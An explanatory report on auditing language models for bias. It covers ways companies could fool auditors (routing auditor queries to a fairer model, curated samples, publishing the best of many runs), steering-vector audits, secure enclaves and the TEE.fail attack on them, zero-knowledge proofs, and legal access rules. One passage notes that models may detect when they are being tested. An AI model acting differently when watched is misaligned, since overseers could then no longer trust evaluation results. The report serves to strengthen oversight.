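A company could deceive an auditor by keeping a second, fairer model and using it only for her queries. It could recognize her by her account or by a pattern in her queries, such as 500 requests that differ only in a name. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that this deception can work perfectly if the company knows the queries, the fairness measure and the pass mark. The company uses its real model if that model would pass. Otherwise, it finds another model that passes and returns that model's answers. An auditor who has no other source of answers can't distinguish the two cases, so her audit can't certify the service behind the interface she used.

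To guard against this, the auditor could also send some of the same prompts from ordinary accounts, spread over several weeks and mixed with unrelated questions. If the official interface shows no gap between Maria and Mark but the ordinary accounts show a 10-point gap, the company should explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, because an API and a consumer product can differ for other reasons. Goyal and colleagues also note that recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could cause a difference that nobody at the company intended.

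Companies can also mislead auditors with genuine records. Suppose a hiring program accepts 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The company gives the auditor real records of 500 men and 500 women, with 250 accepted in each group, so the gap disappears. The auditor could avoid this by drawing the sample herself, or might notice that the acceptance rate for women is 50% in the sample but 30% in the company's totals. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies faking compliance and auditors trying to detect it.

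Selective publication is easier still. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would typically have been about two standard deviations above their true level. A company could likewise run a bias test on many versions of a model, or with many sets of names, and publish the best result.

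Companies have reasons to manipulate audits. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), making a model fairer can make it less accurate for the groups it used to favour, while a good audit result improves the company's image. The paper also describes designing audits that can withstand advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem. Not every clean audit is suspect, but an auditor should say whether the company knew who she was, which prompts she would send and how she would score the answers.

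### Changing gender inside the model

Even if the company is honest, a biased model can pass a prompt test because the auditor chose weak prompts. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tried to solve this problem in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* by changing the model's internal representation of gender or race instead of the words in the prompt.

To do this for gender, they first gave a model sentences full of gender stereotypes and recorded its activations. By comparing sentences that the model associated with women and with men, they found a direction in which the activations moved as the text became more feminine. This direction is called a steering vector. They then gave the model a task with no stated gender and adjusted its activations partway through:

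new activations = original activations − existing gender component + λ × steering vector.

The subtraction cancels any gender that the model has inferred from other details. The number λ then sets a new gender value, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. If gender plays no part in the decision, the result should be the same for every value of λ. The researchers measured how much the result changed, on average, when λ rose by 1.

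In one task, models judged the credit of 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset. Changing only the stated gender shifted Llama 3.1's average probability of calling an applicant a bad risk by 0.7 percentage points. Steering the model using its representation of gender gave a sensitivity of about 5 points, with men worse off. In another task, a model decided whether to convict a defendant after reading one thing the defendant had said. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, switching between African American and mainstream English changed the conviction rate by about 3 points. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers gave a sensitivity of about 20 points.

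To check whether steering had produced these larger figures simply by disrupting the models, the researchers measured how much the credit decisions depended on other facts, such as savings and employment, and found almost no change. Steering also doesn't produce large figures everywhere, since most models showed little bias when steered on university admissions and medical questions.

The best evidence that the credit result was real came from another prompt test, in which the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names. With names that almost always belong to one sex, Llama's gap was 4.3 points, close to the result from steering. When they included names that were only somewhat more common for one sex, the gap fell to 0.5 points. A black-box auditor could have found the bias by choosing the right names, but the first prompt test would have given her little reason to keep looking.

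The results on race are harder to interpret. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by as much as 15 points. Steering suggested the opposite. Cyberey and colleagues see this as a sign that prompt tests are unreliable. But a model may both favour people whom a prompt describes as Black and penalise people who write in African American English. Both results would then matter to users, and a single figure from inside the model would hide one of them. Saul-7B's sensitivity also fell from about 20 to 5 when the researchers derived the steering vector from different texts.

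Steering also creates internal states that real prompts may never produce. High sensitivity is therefore a good reason to search for prompts that reveal the bias, but it doesn't show how often users encounter it. The method assumes that a model represents gender or race along a single direction, which may be too simple. The researchers tested only open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To use the method on a closed model, an auditor would need access to its activations, or the company would have to run the test.

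### Testing a model in a locked box

Some researchers hope auditors won't have to choose between trusting the company and obtaining its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial in which outsiders with no access to the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tested the model using prompts that Google couldn't see. One tester, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

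The trial used a secure enclave, a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how it works. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Google and the tester check that this fingerprint matches software they have agreed on. Google then sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted prompts. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down. This adds less than 5% in computing overhead.

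This would prevent several of the tricks described above. Google couldn't train the model on prompts it had never seen, or send a particular tester's questions to a fairer model. But the tester receives only scores, so a program inside the enclave has to decide which answers are racist, and nobody can read the answers to check the program for mistakes. Google also chooses which model to put in the enclave, and the test can't show by itself that the public uses the same model with the same system prompt and filters.

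In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) described an earlier prototype for checking that the public is using the model that was audited. The model would run in an enclave during both the audit and public use, and each user would receive a signed statement that the answer came from the audited model. They tested the audit stage on a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, using three tests, one of them for toxic answers. The compressed model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts in that test, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor.

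The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave couldn't use graphics processors. It ran about 110 times slower than the ordinary version and cost 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12. The paper's summary gives a cost ratio of 21.7, which leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. Newer hardware has largely solved the speed and cost problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's protected graphics processors add under 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers several linked processors, which large models need.

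Security is now a bigger concern than cost. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. This takes three minutes but requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers don't have but the company that owns the data centre does. In the 2026 trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that tested it. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but a sceptical auditor might prefer another company's data centre.

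### Proving a score with mathematics

Cryptography offers a way to check a result without trusting a chipmaker. A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for claims about language models. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as a fairness gap, and the range of values that would pass.
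2. The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its weights that reveals nothing about them. It can't change the weights later without breaking the match.
3. The auditor reveals her test texts.
4. The company calculates the score and proves that it came from the committed weights and those texts.

The order matters because the company has to fix the model before it sees the test. The fairness measure is

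gap = model's average error on texts about group A − its average error on texts about group B,

where the error is high if the model considers the text improbable. This could show that a model finds praise for a woman engineer less probable than the same praise for a man. But it measures the model's reaction to sentences that the auditor supplies, so it would not directly show what the model writes when a manager asks for a reference.

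These proofs are slow to produce. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for one text of 512 tokens takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and that anyone can check it in less than half a second. At that speed, one processor would need about six days to prove the scores of 4,000 references. They estimated these times by separately measuring the main calculations on artificial numbers, not by completing a proof about a real model. Leading models may also be far larger, so their proofs could take longer.

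*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports similar proving times for other systems. One takes nearly 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-weight model processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. The paper also lists a commercial system whose developer says it proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, the 4,000 references would take about 11 hours. The systems offer different levels of security, so their times aren't directly comparable, but proving time may not be an obstacle for much longer.

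Even a free and perfect proof would establish only the specific claim it was written to prove. If the auditor chose unrepresentative texts, the proof would confirm an unrepresentative score. A proof about the weights would remain valid even if the company later added a sexist system prompt. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a proof as a general guarantee that a model is safe. Even with a proof or an enclave, an auditor would still need usage logs to measure how often the model produces racist or misogynistic output in real use.

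### Why companies resist

Companies' strongest objection to deeper access is that weights are valuable and easy to copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars. A competitor who stole the weights would get the model without paying for the research, and criminals could remove its safeguards. Companies and governments increasingly treat protecting weights as a matter of national security. Training data is a separate problem because it may contain private information or reveal how the company built its model.

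Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. The company could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run approved programs there, including ones that read activations or fine-tune the model. Auditors who need more freedom could work at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

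Training data can also stay with its owner during an audit. EleutherAI, an AI research group, and the privacy organisation OpenMined showed that outsiders could investigate a private training dataset without the owner revealing its contents. An auditor could use a similar arrangement to count how often job references in the data praise women for their technical skill.

These safeguards are imperfect. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees certain combinations of weights and activations through a remote interface may be able to reconstruct the weights. Companies therefore have good reason to refuse some requests, and an independent referee could settle disputes about them. Black-box access also carries risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary API access to extract training data or to train a competing model on the answers. Companies accept that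 risk from millions of customers, so the risk from a few vetted auditors should be judged by how much it adds to the total.

Companies also argue that auditors don't need deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable if the auditor only wants to measure a gap between groups and the company answers honestly, but it is much weaker if she wants to find the cause of the gap or suspects that the company is manipulating the answers. Source code is also the wrong comparison, because a language model's weights determine most of its behaviour.

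Companies may also refuse deeper access because they worry about what an auditor would find. Casper and colleagues point out that the auditor might discover poor performance or careless management, which could damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Better security against theft won't persuade a company that is mainly worried about such findings.

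## Who is allowed to test, and who can compel access?

AI companies can withhold a model's weights from auditors, and their contracts let them restrict tests of their public products. A company will probably never contact someone who sends its chatbot a few hundred prompts about Maria and Mark, but it can suspend that person's account. No American law gives outsiders a general right to test a chatbot or see its logs. The European Union has created a right of this kind for some researchers, but by May 2026 none of them had obtained any data.

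### What the terms of service forbid

The strictest rules apply to the products most people use. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover ChatGPT for individuals, prohibit "Automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output" and bypassing rate limits. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban access to Claude "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission. An auditor who wanted 4,000 references from either product would have to type the requests by hand or recruit volunteers.

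Automated requests through the API are normally allowed. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which govern its API, forbid extracting data by any method other than the API. But the API may not behave like the consumer product. Researchers who automate a browser instead run into bot detection and, according to *Testing the Black Box* (2026), risk losing their accounts or receiving a lawyer's letter. The contracts therefore encourage auditors to test the version whose results companies can most easily dismiss. Google, for example, objected that the Anti-Defamation League had tested a developer version of Gemini.

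Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires prior authorisation for "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", for example by jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Asking for a job reference wouldn't break this rule, but deliberately provoking racist answers, as Google's crowdworkers did with LaMDA, probably would. The policy also bans creating multiple accounts "to avoid detection", which makes it harder for an auditor to check whether a company recognises her and gives her a fairer model than other users get.

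Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes could harm it, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover publishing a sexist answer that the model really gave. That reading is uncharitable, because Anthropic invites users to report biased answers, but a cautious university lawyer might still worry about it.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' rules as of November 2025 and found that researchers often have to guess what they may do. For example, OpenAI banned using its services to infer people's sensitive attributes. That could rule out asking a model to state an applicant's race and sex, as Gaebler and colleagues did. OpenAI may not object when the auditor has invented the names, but Davidson and colleagues could not tell whether the rule exempts research. They read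 the terms but did not interview researchers, so their study doesn't show how often companies enforce such rules.

Some counts of restrictive terms overstate the barriers to bias audits. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that six of nine AI providers restrict benchmarking, which means running standardised tests on a model. Of the six, only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five prohibit using their services to build competing products, which a bias audit does not do. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, but OpenAI is a competitor, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

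### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. In the one case it describes, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures and repeatedly lost his account without warning. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. This evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often. Fear of suspension may do more damage than the suspensions themselves, because a researcher who loses her account also loses it for all her other work.

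Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people for good-faith research, even if it breaks the terms of service. The American laws that worry researchers most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows them over bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend accounts for such research, and to offer a transparent appeal if a suspension happens anyway. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and, where necessary, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

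Companies and researchers could easily disagree about what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for research into security flaws, but reserved "sole discretion" to decide who qualified. Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on the researcher's conduct, which she could defend in court if necessary. They point out that troublemakers posing as researchers would lose the protection if they broke the rules. Universities and nonprofits could also vouch for researchers and give them traceable API keys, although a company might agree to work only with friendly institutions.

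In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research". It remained unclear exactly what that covered, including whether a test for sexist job references would count.

A 90-day embargo makes sense for a flaw that thieves could exploit, but it works badly for racist answers, because the company could use that time to fix the answer to the one prompt reported, and nobody else could then confirm the finding. Journalists could retest Google's "alone with" warnings in August 2026 only because the first users had published them immediately.

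*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, called for a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a shared centre that would pass each report to other companies whose models might have the same flaw. A form that records the model version, the time and the steps to reproduce an answer would supply much of the information that screenshots leave out. Anthropic's policy gives users an email address and a feedback button for reporting biased answers, but neither creates a public record that a journalist could search.

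### The Copyright Office decision

According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss asked the US government for a narrower protection: an exemption from Section 1201 for researchers who bypass access controls on generative AI to study bias, including racial and gender bias. It would also have let them share their methods and findings. The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant such exemptions every three years. Opponents said that supporters had not shown that the research would avoid infringing copyright. The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption.

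The government refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, agreed that research into AI trustworthiness was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201.

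Her reasoning is persuasive, because an exemption would not have stopped a company from suspending an account. The decision also doesn't make bias research illegal, since someone who asks a chatbot for job references isn't bypassing an access control. But researchers who need to bypass one could still be liable. The exemptions last for three years, so the refusal remains in effect in December 2026, and the next set is due in October 2027.

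### Research programmes run by the companies

Several companies voluntarily help outside researchers. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on topics including fairness. An audit as large as Facchini's, which made 248,400 calls, would fit within that budget only if each call cost less than half a cent. The credits work only on publicly available models, and recipients must still follow the usual rules.

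OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, which excludes most freelance journalists. OpenAI chooses the recipients itself, partly by whether a proposal fits its research priorities. It reviews applications four times a year and issues credits about four to six weeks after each review. A researcher who applied in October 2026, when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.1, would have to wait for the December review and might not receive credits until after the model shuts down on 14 January.

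Anthropic's programme is for work on AI safety and alignment, so a study of sexist references may not qualify. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes two routes for people who need an exemption from the usage policy. Close collaborators of Anthropic employees can ask those employees to seek approval, and specialists in jailbreaking can apply to a programme that pays for reports of flaws. Longpre and colleagues had warned that access could depend on connections, as it does in the first route.

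OpenAI also started a fellowship for external safety researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI (2026) lists ethics and safety evaluation among the fellowship's priorities. Fellows receive a stipend and mentoring, but The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that they get no access to internal systems. They could run a larger test of ChatGPT than most academics can afford, but without that access they couldn't count racist answers in OpenAI's logs.

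Companies usually keep tighter control when they give outsiders deeper access. For example, OpenAI kept the right to redact when outsiders investigated its agents in 2026. Brundage and colleagues write that outside evaluators rarely get to test a model more than a few weeks before its release. They add that some companies, including Google DeepMind, often don't name the evaluators they use. Readers then can't check whether an evaluator has other business with the company or has published anything critical.

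A company has good reasons to remove security details or users' private information from an auditor's report. But if it can also remove embarrassing results, a favourable report is weak evidence. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing the agreement before she starts, including who pays her and what the company may delete. She could then mark and explain every deletion.

### What the law can compel

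Legal powers matter most when a company would rather not cooperate. They differ greatly in who can use them.

| Power | Who can use it | What it could reveal in a dispute | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Internal data, such as how often a kind of answer appeared | Available for Google Search and X; duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027 |
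| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Researchers, including some at nonprofits | Public data, such as Grok's replies on X | Same services and dates |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Company documents and the results of testing the model | Commission able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | City officials; the public can read published summaries | Differences in how often a hiring tool selects each group | Enforced since July 2023 |
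| Court-ordered disclosure | The parties to a lawsuit | Logs, internal tests and emails relevant to the claim | Depends on the case |

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) lets researchers use these services' internal data to study "systemic risks", which include threats to fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. The Act already applies to Google Search, including AI Overviews. A researcher could ask Google how many of these summaries carried a safety warning in July 2026, before the publicity, when the search named a nationality.

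The researcher applies to a national regulator, which examines the request and passes it to the company, according to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The company therefore doesn't choose the researcher or decide whether the findings are published, which is a large improvement on the voluntary programmes.

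The process has been slow since it opened in October 2025. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported in May 2026 that researchers had filed almost 50 requests without obtaining any data. One of the first came from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which asked how many people still visit websites after reading an AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access for this investigation, but they don't mention any data from Google. Even if a request about racist answers succeeded, the data might arrive long after the company had replaced the system.

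It is uncertain how much of a chatbot the Act covers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, a researcher might be able to request data under the Act about ChatGPT's search answers on Algerians, but not about how it writes references for women.

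Article 40(12) covers data that are already public, and researchers can use it without a regulator's approval. It fits Grok well, because Grok replies in public on X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The provision will help much less with ChatGPT, because most conversations are private. It might let researchers collect search answers automatically despite OpenAI's ban, but nobody can test that until the duties begin in January.

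### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives its strongest powers to officials. The Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. If the documents aren't enough, it can test a model through an API or with deeper access, including to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

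As written, this power comes closest to the white-box audits that Casper and colleagues recommend. But the Commission may evaluate a model only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. A few sexist references would probably not be enough to justify an evaluation, and researchers can't demand one. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

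The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. National bodies that protect people from discrimination can request the required documentation and, if that is insufficient, ask for a test of the system. These powers would be much more useful for a rejected applicant's complaint than for a complaint about an offensive joke. The main duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

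### Local Law 144

New York City already requires audits of some hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, an employer can't use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects.

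If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may keep using the tool after publishing this figure. Like other comparisons of group averages, the ratio doesn't account for differences in qualifications.

The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the company that uses or sells it, but the employer or the tool's vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules also cover only tools that largely determine the decision. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise CVs and then decides for herself probably doesn't need an audit, even if the summaries consistently understate women's qualifications.

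A 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest broke the law, because an employer might not use such a tool or might have decided that the law doesn't cover it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A published audit may also be out of date, because a vendor can change its model within the year.

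### Lawsuits

Courts can order the most detailed disclosure. In a copyright case, OpenAI had to hand over 20 million chats. A job applicant who claimed that a chatbot had rejected her because of her race could ask for the system prompt, internal bias tests and records of other applicants. But she would first need a legal claim that survives the company's attempts to have it dismissed, and someone who has only seen a racist answer may not have one.

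A court orders disclosure for the benefit of the parties to a lawsuit. The judge may forbid them to publish the evidence, and the case can settle before anyone describes that evidence in open court. A lawsuit can therefore resolve a dispute without the public learning any more about how the model behaves.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Companies have serious arguments against compulsory audits besides the risk to trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues cite research that found no clear standard for an effective audit. Requiring audits by law before one exists could produce expensive paperwork and misplaced trust, a concern that New York's experience supports. A company could also reasonably argue that an auditor who has to find something wrong to get attention isn't neutral either.

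Researchers reply that a company shouldn't choose its own examiner. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other organisations that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Existing American rules leave a large gap in what companies must report. As Goyal and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires the makers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but defines these narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a chatbot could insult thousands of Muslims a day without its maker having to report it.

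New York's weak results are a better argument against vague rules and poor enforcement than against audits themselves. A stronger law could have a regulator, rather than the company, choose an auditor who is paid from a fee on the whole industry and must publish her methods. Companies might still withhold information, and the regulator might choose badly.

Lawmakers also have to choose between a few auditors with deep access and many with little. Goyal and colleagues point out that auditors with deep access may be less independent, because they work closely with the company. Disputes about racism and misogyny probably require both kinds of auditor. A safe harbour and cheaper queries would help most with paired-prompt tests. Counting offensive answers in private conversations requires someone to examine the logs, and few users would want their logs open to anyone who asked.
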